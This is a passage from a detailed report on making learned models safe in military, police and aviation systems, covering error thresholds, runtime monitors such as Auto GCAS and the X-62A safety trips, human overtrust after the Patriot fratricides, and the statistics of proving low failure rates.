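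A week earlier, the government had announced a new legal framework that would require independent testing for bias and create a watchdog that could seek court injunctions against forces that break the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) added that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies. But under the Home Office's earlier plan for the Idemia software, laboratory evidence will inform the initial settings, and police may consider later national changes "as a matter of operational policy". Unless the new law alters that plan, police could again loosen the threshold within a month of tightening it.

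### What is known about military target recognition

Military systems face the same trade-off, but less evidence about them is public. The US Department of Defense had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. They include Maven, which picks out objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. The auditors also examined automatic target recognition. The best-known accuracy figures for such systems come from officials' remarks and journalists' interviews, without the test conditions or thresholds that the National Physical Laboratory published for the police.

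*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Patrick Tucker, 2021), in the trade publication Defense One, reports a named Air Force general's remarks about an experimental targeting program. Developers had trained the program on images of a single missile seen at a slant. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. Such poor calibration would defeat a threshold based on the relative harm of the two errors. A commander who had set a cut-off of 90%, because a wrong strike seemed nine times as bad as a missed target, would have accepted alerts that were wrong about three times in four.

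Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Katrina Manson, 2024) reports soldiers' estimates that analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven, which fell to 30% or less in snow. These estimates deserve some weight because they come from Maven's users, but they count only missed tanks, not false alarms. A detector can find 60% of tanks and also mark hundreds of lorries as tanks. Maven's more tolerable average also masks its poor rate in snow.

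The most contested figure concerns Lavender, a system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham (2024), for *'Lavender'* in the magazine +972, that staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct. They also said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. No outsider has been able to examine the sample.

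If the officers' account is accurate, the 90% is the share of marks that were right, so about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly. The figure also depends on the staff's own judgement of who was a militant. One officer said that the number of targets depended on how broadly the army defined a militant, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers. Accuracy measured under one definition is weak evidence of accuracy for names added under a looser one, just as accuracy measured at one match threshold is weak evidence for the extra matches a police force gets by lowering it. In both cases the model stays the same but its failure rate changes, so the official who accepted the original risk ought to approve the new setting too.

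## Designing so that a model's error does not become an accident

When no decision threshold brings both kinds of error under their limits, engineers can train a better model or change the system around it. The surrounding design matters more as the target gets stricter. A model that errs once in 100 hours may meet a target of one failure in 50 hours on its own. If the target is one failure in a million hours, testing could hardly show that the model was good enough. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that assuring the safety of an autonomous controller by traditional methods may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Engineers with such a target assume that the model will err and try to make the error harmless.

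### Restricting where the model works, and freezing it

The easiest change is to use the model only where it works well. Suppose a model makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours of use, and 80% of those errors happen in the 10% of hours with fog. If operators switch it off in fog, it makes an average of 0.2 dangerous errors in the remaining 900 hours, or one per 4,500 hours of use. But they must then work without it in fog, when they may need it most.

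Hobbs and colleagues, most of them affiliated with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), set out limits for a proposed flight test called Have Leash. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. It would do so only in daylight and clear weather, and within a band of altitudes that keeps it away from terrain. The leader would fly a planned manoeuvre. If another aircraft came close, a safety pilot on board the wingman would take control. Early runs could use a simulated leader, so that the wingman could not collide with a real one.

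Such limits work only if someone notices when the system crosses them, so "clear weather" needs a measurable definition. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a self-parking car. They divide fog into five bands by visibility, from over 1,610 metres to under 60 metres, and set similar bands for rain, snow, light and speed. They then refine the boundaries with software that learns if–then rules from simulated drives. If the fog variable in these rules also means visibility, one rule lets the car operate in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2,600 metres, but not when it is higher. That looks like an artefact of the simulated data, so an engineer should read such rules before anyone relies on them.

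The sensors that check the conditions also make mistakes. If a fog detector misses a tenth of the foggy hours in the first example, the model runs for 910 hours and averages 0.28 errors in that time, or one every 3,250 hours. The National Academies committee warns that such a detector may itself depend on learned vision, with the same high error rates as the component it protects.

Freezing the model ensures that the version in use is the one engineers tested. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), written for European space projects, calls this offline learning. But a frozen model cannot correct its own errors, so the National Academies committee wants an outer loop in which engineers collect examples of anything new, retrain the model and change the system's behaviour to match.

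### Letting the model decline to answer

A model can also pass doubtful cases to a person or a simpler system. Suppose that it sorts 10,000 images a day and gets 100 wrong. If it sends the 500 images with the least certain scores to a person, and these include 60 of the errors, it gets 40 of the other 9,500 wrong. The error rate on the images it sorts itself falls from 1% to about 0.4%, but someone now has to check 500 images a day.

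Abstention catches only the errors that come with low confidence. The experimental Air Force program that was right a quarter of the time while reporting 90% confidence would almost never have abstained. A novelty detector is meant to catch such errors by comparing each input with the kinds of object in the training data. The National Academies committee recommends one for every learned component, but expects it to err too, because a network learns only the features that its training task requires. For example, a network can tell tanks from lorries by their tracks and turrets without detecting a red cross on a roof, so it may treat an ambulance as an ordinary lorry. Engineers can test the detector on objects that they kept out of the training data, though these may not resemble those it encounters in use.

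A system that abstains can still try to get a better view. If a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the committee would have the car slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night. A drone could circle for a better angle, although the extra time may expose it to enemy fire.

### Adding a channel that fails differently

Most aircraft have three or four redundant channels and use voting to identify failures, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). Voting works well against random hardware faults, because two working computers will outvote a broken one. But copies of one model make the same errors, so a second channel helps against model errors only if it works differently, for instance by using radar instead of a camera.

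The rule for combining two channels also changes the balance between false alarms and misses. For example, a camera system and a radar system might each miss 5% of missile launchers and wrongly flag 1% of other vehicles, with independent errors.

| Rule | Launchers missed | Other vehicles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 5% | 1% |
| Flag only if both agree | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Flag if either reports a launcher | 0.25% | 1.99% |

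A programme might require agreement before a strike but accept either report when it is only deciding where to look next.

If one in ten of each system's false flags comes from something that both systems misidentify, such as a lorry carrying long steel pipes, the rule that requires agreement wrongly flags about 0.11% of vehicles, roughly eleven times the figure in the table. Different sensors can still share a power supply, a clock or a map, and two teams can build different systems from the same mistaken requirement. A second channel also adds weight and cost. When the two channels disagree, there is no third to settle the matter, so the designers have to choose a default, such as holding fire.

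### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor checks whether carrying out the model's command would be dangerous, not whether the model is right, and it overrides dangerous commands. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, with authority to steer the system into a safe condition.

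A monitor can keep an aircraft from hitting the ground when the model flying it makes an error. The monitor's designers first choose a fallback manoeuvre, such as rolling upright and pulling up at 5 g. Many times a second, the monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre started at that moment, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. The model keeps control as long as the path clears the ground by more than a set margin. When the clearance shrinks to that margin, the monitor starts the manoeuvre, and it returns control to the model once the aircraft is climbing safely.

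The height needed to recover depends on how steep the dive is. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second that takes one second to roll upright loses about 240 metres recovering from a 30-degree dive and about 680 metres from a 60-degree dive. It loses almost no height if it was already level. The monitor can therefore let the model fly level at 150 metres, but intervene while the aircraft is still above 680 metres in a 60-degree dive. A fixed minimum height of 700 metres would also protect against these dives, but it would rule out low flying.

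The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman at exactly the minimum distance from its leader and closing too fast to stop. It has broken no limit yet, but a collision is already unavoidable. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, deal with this by defining a margin over the whole fallback. In simplified notation:

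m = the smaller of (the lowest h(t) from t = 0 to t = T) and h_b(T)

Here *h(t)* measures how far the aircraft is from breaking a limit *t* seconds into the fallback. *h_b(T)* is zero or more if the aircraft ends the fallback in a state it can hold indefinitely, such as level flight. While *m* is zero or more, the aircraft can still fall back safely.

Engineers can verify the monitor's protection even though they cannot verify the model, because the protection does not depend on what the model commands. They need to show that the monitor predicts the aircraft's path correctly and acts in time, and that the aircraft can fly the recovery manoeuvre, but they do not need to explain why a network commanded a dive. People wrote the monitor's rules, and it uses a few measured quantities instead of millions of pixels, so reviewers can check the code and testers can concentrate on extreme values.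 *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes monitors as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers.

The proof applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft, though, and real aircraft behave differently. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues flew their monitor on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, with a human pilot in the role of the untrusted controller. Their version blends the two commands instead of switching between them:

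command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command

The value of λ rises from 0 towards 1 as the margin shrinks. Pilots deliberately tried to fly through an altitude floor, a ceiling and the edge of a permitted area, and to pull more than 4 g. The monitor completed all 14 test points. The aircraft still exceeded its g-limits by fractions of a g, because its controls respond in more complicated ways than they do in the simplified model. It also bobbed gently near the altitude limits as authority passed back and forth. Neither effect was dangerous at those heights, but a monitor working close to the ground would need a wider margin to allow for them.

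According to the Pentagon's guidebook, a monitor makes the software more complex, requires more computing and adds another component to verify. The guidebook also describes defining the safety boundary, and checking it in real time, as a significant challenge. For weapons this problem is often insurmountable, because the monitor must measure the danger without relying on the model. It can measure altitude and distance this way, but recognising a civilian lorry would require another learned model. On an armed drone, a monitor could block strikes outside an approved area, near friendly units that report their positions, or on listed protected sites such as schools, but it would not protect a bus on a road inside the approved area.

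ECSS recommends a similar arrangement, which it calls a "safety cage", but its guidance still excludes the most critical category of space software.

### What a monitor does to the failure rate

Suppose a model makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors. The combined failure rate is 0.001 errors per hour × 0.001 misses per error, or one failure per million hours.

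A monitor that breaks down once in 1,000 hours is different from one that misses one error in 1,000, because a breakdown lasts until someone finds it. If technicians test the monitor only every 100 hours, a breakdown goes unnoticed for 50 hours on average, so the monitor is out of action about 5% of the time. If the model makes an error once in 1,000 hours, the system then fails about 5 times in 100,000 hours. Testing the monitor before every two-hour flight cuts its downtime to 0.1% and the system's failure rate from this cause to one in a million hours.

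Shared causes do the same damage. If 5% of the model's dangerous errors also defeat the monitor, the rate is:

0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005 per hour

That is again about 5 failures in 100,000 hours, about fifty times the simple product. A false satellite position could make both the model and the monitor fail, because the model would fly too low while the monitor checked the clearance over the wrong hill. Perfecting the monitor against all other errors would prevent only about one failure in 50. A separate altimeter that cut the shared errors to 0.1% would reduce the rate to about 2 failures in a million hours, so the money is better spent on the altimeter.

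Monitors also raise false alarms. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly triggers the fallback, the monitor intervenes needlessly about once every 28 hours, or 36 times for every real error by the model.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighters

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which AFRL developed for fighters such as the F-16, monitors a human pilot's flying. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a digital terrain map, and prompts the pilot before taking over. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes how it saved a student who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet before it rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off.

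The requirements for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) are, in order of priority, "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions", so the system's purpose comes last. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the detailed rules. Auto GCAS must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. An aircraft can still crash in each of these situations, but the exceptions make sense because a sudden climb beneath a tanker could kill both crews, and a pilot whom the system kept interrupting would probably turn it off. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) likewise treats "do no harm" and avoiding needless activations as requirements for any complete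 design.

In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. That record is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about one in 560, so by itself it would not establish the one-in-1,000 miss rate in the example above. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and expects the system to prevent 98% of those accidents. The saves are evidence of benefit, since few of the pilots could have recovered unaided, but they do not measure how often the system intervenes unnecessarily.

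Shapiro reports that the system was fully functional by the early 1990s, but the programme was nearly lost when the Air Force halted work on the basis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis of those data had left out flying hours. After adding them, he concluded that this one technology addressed more than three quarters of deaths in fighter aircraft.

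A monitor that works regardless of why a pilot dived should also work when a neural network is flying. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested one in a simulation of the X-62A flown by a network that had learned by trial and error. After its developers tuned it, the monitor kept the simulated aircraft within its limits.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

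Learned agents have flown the real X-62A since December 2022, when they made 12 test flights. The aircraft's main protection is a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that checks more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the aircraft nears one of these limits, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Hobbs and colleagues add that the experimental controller may use only part of the F-16's range of speeds and manoeuvres, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover.

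Because safety did not rest on the agents, engineers could change them quickly. AFRL reported that one team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours. The later flights led up to mock dogfights in 2023, in which the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. During the dogfights, no safety pilot had to use the switch that disengages the AI. That record does not cover automatic trips, and 21 flights are far too few to show how the agents would perform without protection.

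The trips need space to work. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially", before they slowly improve. That delay is tolerable with a few thousand feet of clear air, but an aircraft flying low through a valley may not have time to recover.

Testing has since moved closer to operational use. AIN's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent used live infrared sensor data to fly 27 intercepts against a crewed T-38 jet over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026) reports that a parallel programme tested improved rules for keeping agents within user-set limits. By July, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was flying agents on modified standard F-16s whose pilots can switch between human and AI control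 (DARPA, 2026). All these aircraft still have someone in the cockpit as a final safeguard, which the same agent would lack on an uncrewed fighter.

### A person as the last safeguard

The Patriot air defence missile shows how a human safeguard can fail. Patriot classified radar tracks with rules that engineers had written, rather than with a learned model. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

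The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, concluded that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered missiles of that type from around the world instead of the threat expected from Iraq. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's electronic identification and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the full picture of the airspace. The board thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

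A 2005 report on Patriot by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. It called for more operator involvement and control. It also pointed to the low base rate of threats, since Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in a campaign with some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. The batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a tiny error rate would have led them to fire on some of them.

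The system classified the Tornado, but the crew made the decision to launch the missile that destroyed it. Their decision was a weak second safeguard because almost everything they knew came from the system they were supposed to check.

Newer experiments suggest that people also defer to AI when they have their own evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

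In Holbrook and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), volunteers playing drone operators judged from briefly shown images whether a target was an enemy, then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They had already given their own answers before hearing the robot's, so asking operators for their view first does not seem to be enough to prevent overtrust. Neither experiment involved trained military crews, who may do better. But expertise reduced the radiologists' deference without eliminating it, and combat adds time pressure.

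Judging by these figures, an unaided human check may deserve little credit. If a model makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours and an operator catches 46% of them, one gets through about every 1,850 hours. If the operator catches 20%, one gets through every 1,250 hours. The monitor in the earlier illustration let through one in a million hours. Operators should do better when they have evidence the model lacked, such as a radio call from a friendly unit, and enough time to use it. A programme that relies on operators should measure how many wrong outputs they catch under realistic conditions, including errors that testers insert on purpose.

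### When stopping is itself dangerous

Many safeguards rely on a system being able to stop safely when its output is uncertain. A face-matching program can return no match, and a ground robot can halt. But an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and the Patriot crew could not safely hold fire, because if the track had been a real missile, it could have killed them.

Systems like these need a degraded mode, which keeps the essential function going without the suspect component. An uncrewed aircraft might climb to a safe height and fly home along a planned route under conventional software. An air defence battery might keep tracking, warn people to take cover, and hand the firing decision to a unit with a better view. The right mode can change within minutes, as the ban on automatic recovery during refuelling shows, so designers need to choose one for each phase of a mission.

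The degraded mode also needs its own target failure rate. In the earlier illustration, the monitor intervenes about 37 times per 1,000 hours, once for a real error and 36 times needlessly. If the degraded mode may cause at most one accident in a million hours, it can fail no more than once in 37,000 activations. Cutting the needless interventions to a tenth relaxes that limit to about one in 4,600. A rule against needless intervention therefore makes the degraded mode's target easier to meet, as well as sparing the pilot some annoyance.

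## Testing: how much evidence a failure rate needs

A design with a monitor and a degraded mode relies on several failure rates: how often the model errs, how often the monitor misses an error, and how often the degraded mode fails. Testers have to show that each rate is as low as the design assumes. How much testing this takes depends mainly on how low the rate is.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When that chance is only 5%, a system as bad as p would rarely pass, so testers who see no failures can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p. Solving for n gives:

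(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The sign detector may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 15,000 approaches to signs without a miss, or 7,500 flights at two signs per flight.

If the system fails once, the test needs more trials, because a bad system could easily fail only once in a short test. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of at most one failure in n trials is about (1 + np) × e^(−np), which drops to 5% when n is about 4.7 ÷ p.

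| Target | Testing needed with no failures | Testing needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 uses | 3,000 uses | 4,700 uses |
| 2 in 10,000 approaches | 15,000 approaches | 23,700 approaches |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 54 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 5,400 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 340,000 years | 540,000 years |

Testers have to decide in advance how many failures they will allow. If they plan for 15,000 approaches but would extend the test to 23,700 after one miss, a detector exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the developers correct the model after the miss, testers have to restart the count because the earlier approaches tested a different model.

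The zero-failure test also often fails good systems. A detector that misses signs at half the permitted rate has a 78% chance of at least one miss in 15,000 approaches. It would need a miss rate about 1/28 of the limit to pass nine times out of ten. A longer test that allows some failures is fairer. If ten misses are allowed in 84,800 approaches, a detector with half the permitted miss rate passes 77% of the time, but the test is more than five times as long.

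The 95% describes the test, not the chance that a particular system is good enough. Suppose developers submit 100 detectors, of which five are nearly perfect and 95 are exactly at the limit. All five good ones pass, and so do about five of the others, because a detector at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. About half of the detectors that pass at 95% confidence are therefore no better than the limit.

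### Why Pai's sample size is different

Pai calculates that the sign detector needs at least 26,393 independent samples. The figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average in a sample can stray from the true average:

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here *ε* is the largest acceptable gap between the error rate in the sample and the true rate, and *δ* is the permitted chance of a larger gap. The model may miss up to 12.4% of images before the component exceeds its limit, but must miss no more than 10% in testing. Pai sets *ε* at 0.012, half the difference between those two rates, and *δ* at one in 1,000. If the model misses 10% of 26,393 test images, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%.

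That result measures the rate of a common error, a miss in one image, to within about one percentage point. It does not bound how often the component misses a whole sign, because the images of one faded sign may all fail together. Hoeffding's inequality is also poorly suited to rare failures, since it would require 380 million approaches to measure the missed-sign rate to within 1 in 10,000 at the same *δ*.

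The bound is pessimistic even for single images, because it holds for any distribution of errors. Pai notes that an approximation based on the normal curve could allow a smaller sample. For these values, it gives about 7,000.

The 26,393 images must be independent. Images from the same approach resemble each other, so testers would need to film 26,393 approaches and use one image from each. With that many approaches, they could instead keep all 12 images from each and test the missed-sign limit directly, with one failure allowed.

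### Rates too low to test

Two papers published in 1993 explained why testing alone cannot establish the lowest failure rates. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

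Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. They applied this to an experimental program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after programmers had removed 23 bugs. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that cause failures least often take the longest to find.

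*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the average time then expected between failures. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so reliability isn't guaranteed to keep improving.

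Redundancy does not solve this problem either, because it yields very low failure rates only if the failures are independent, and no feasible test can establish that they are. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and coincident errors occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no coincident errors. Engineers who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate of 3 in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

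The same difficulty arises with the model and monitor described earlier. Testers could check the model's rate of one dangerous error per 1,000 hours by running it for 3,000 hours without a failure, and the monitor's miss rate of one in 1,000 by giving it 3,000 dangerous commands and confirming that it catches them all. Both tests are practical, but checking the combined rate of one failure in a million hours directly would take 3 million hours. Without that test, the combined figure depends on an engineering argument that the model and monitor do not fail for the same reason.

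According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion of a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To expect a million hours without a failure, that person must either watch it run that long without failing or start with strong reasons to trust it. A good record with other programs is weak evidence. For an observer who again starts with no opinion, the probability that the next project succeeds after n successes in n projects is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so five successes out of five leave a one in seven chance of failure.

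These arguments apply to both learned models and hand-written software because they concern the amount of evidence, not how the program works. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such low failure rates. They cite British nuclear guidance under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A similar limit on claimed reliability makes sense for learned components. A large test programme could verify the sign detector's target, but not a target of one failure in a billion hours.

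### Starting with some confidence

Bayesian methods reduce the amount of testing needed by taking into account what assessors already know. They usually require a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Few assessors can justify their choice of distribution, and when a test produces no failures, that choice can determine the conclusion.

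Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a conservative version. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate meets the developers' goal. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the claim the least support. When the test has no failures, the result is approximately:

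odds after the test = [θ ÷ (1 − θ)] × e^((p − ε) × n)

In this formula, *θ* is the prior confidence that the rate is no worse than the goal *ε*, *p* is the limit the assessor wants to show, and *n* is the number of failure-free trials. A final confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars, setting the limit at human drivers' rate of about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

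For the sign detector, with an invented goal of 2 misses in a million, the same calculation gives about 3,800 approaches for an assessor who starts 90% confident, 15,000 for one who starts at 50%, and 26,000 for one who starts at 10%. The first assessor needs fewer approaches because 90% confidence already means odds of 9 to 1, which the test only has to double. If that assessor should have started at 50%, the 3,800 approaches justify a final confidence of only 68%.

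The 90% figure then needs its own evidence, which Zhao and colleagues suggest could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, the record of similar systems, and simulation. The figure is plausible for a monitor with a few hand-written rules but much harder to justify for a neural network, and Littlewood and Strigini's one-in-seven calculation suggests that a short record adds little. The method also cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below the developers' goal, however long the test runs.

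Under this method, a failure during testing adds a lot to the mileage required. For a limit of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles, a test with one fatality needs about 1.15 billion miles under the 4.7 ÷ p rule, but 3.88 billion under the conservative method. The conservative method needs more because a sceptic can believe that a good car would almost never have had that accident, which makes the accident strong evidence that the car is bad.

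Evidence from one place or version may not transfer to another. Suppose a car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city and its makers want to use it in a second. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, no more driving is necessary. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million miles there. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million. That is more than the first city required, partly because the assessor had strong prior confidence in the car's performance in the first city but can only compare the second city with the first.

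Conservative statistical methods do not make up for missing detail in a failure log, and the missing detail can even make an assessor more confident. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a driving monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes, and whose log may record failures without showing whether they were false alarms or misses. In the paper's example, an assessor knows only the lowest plausible total failure rate. After one failure of unknown type, a finite number of further successes restores the assessor's confidence. If the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, confidence falls to zero and no number of successes can restore it, because the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would virtually never raise one. Successes can restore confidence if the assessor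 can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure. Testers should therefore record false positives and false negatives separately and collect evidence about both.

All these calculations treat trials as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relax that assumption by adding another unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous run failed. Their method suits a detector that misses a dark car in one frame and keeps missing it in the next ones.

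### Faster trials, simulated trials and the profile of use

Testers can also try to run more trials in the same time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program receiving one input a day, which testers can check in a tenth of a second, could be tested to a one-in-a-billion failure probability in 1.3 years. The same test would take over a million years for a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second, because it has far more inputs to get right in each hour of use. Checking the answers also takes time. Computers can run millions of face-matching searches quickly, but someone has to know who is in the pictures to tell whether the matches are right.

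Testers can also concentrate on difficult cases. Suppose low sun affects 1% of approaches to no-entry signs, and the detector makes all its misses there. It can then miss up to 2% of signs in low sun and still meet its overall limit, and checking this takes only 150 low-sun approaches. But this works only if the testers are right about where the misses occur. If the detector also misses one sign in 2,500 in ordinary light, those misses alone put it at about twice the overall limit, and the low-sun test cannot reveal them.

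Simulation can produce many rare and dangerous test cases. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that the self-driving car company Waymo had driven 20 million miles on roads and simulated 10 billion. Simulated miles count towards a failure rate only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that would make the real system fail. Those conditions must also occur as often in simulation as in real use, or the estimate must be corrected for the difference.

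A third approach builds the failure rate from the profile of use. The method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* divides the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, testers estimate how likely an input is to fall there in use and how often the model makes mistakes on slightly altered inputs nearby. They multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the results to get the overall failure rate. Each test image gives more information than a single pass or fail, and testers can change the profile for a new site without repeating every test.

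The method assumes that the profile is right, that every input in a cell has the same correct answer, and that the cells the testers examined are representative of the rest. Testing a model on slightly altered copies of a tank picture shows how it handles similar pictures, but not how it would handle a type of tank missing from the data, so a thousand altered copies of one picture should not count as a thousand independent trials.

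### The Pentagon's rules for test data

Operational testing checks whether a finished system works in the conditions where troops will use it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, in force since 9 December 2024, sets the rules for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and distinguishes four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Use | Do the developers see it? |
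|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model; testers may not use it to judge operational performance | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring what the trained model can and cannot do | Yes, shared with the testers |
| Independent test | Judging performance in operational use | No |

The independent set must not contain any item from the other three. It must represent operational use and include both familiar and new kinds of examples, and it may contain synthetic data. Testers must also allow for spurious or erroneous inputs.

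Keeping this set from the developers prevents them from selecting a model that merely got lucky on it. Suppose they train ten models that each miss 10% of images, and try all ten on the same 1,000 test images. If the models' errors are independent, the best one will miss about 8.5% of those images, although none of the models is better than the others. On a set that the developers have never seen, the chosen model would miss around 10% again. The set protects less if they retrain the model after learning which images it got wrong, so testers need fresh data. The manual provides for the independent set to grow over time.

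A test set that mixes ordinary and unusual examples is good at exposing weaknesses, but its overall error rate is not the failure rate in use, because unusual inputs may be much rarer in the field. Testers should report the error rate for each group separately and weight the two rates by how often each kind of input is expected in use.

The Department of Defense requires testers to define what makes a test adequate. Its suggested measures include how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether the combinations of features found in the field also occur in the test. The department's manual does not set a confidence level or a minimum number of trials, so each programme has to work these out itself.

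The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), generative AI and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. It therefore does not cover large language models or networks like the simulated X-62A pilot. A programme should check the department's Directives Division website for amendments to the manual before writing its test plan.

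### Designing tests, and taking risks in them

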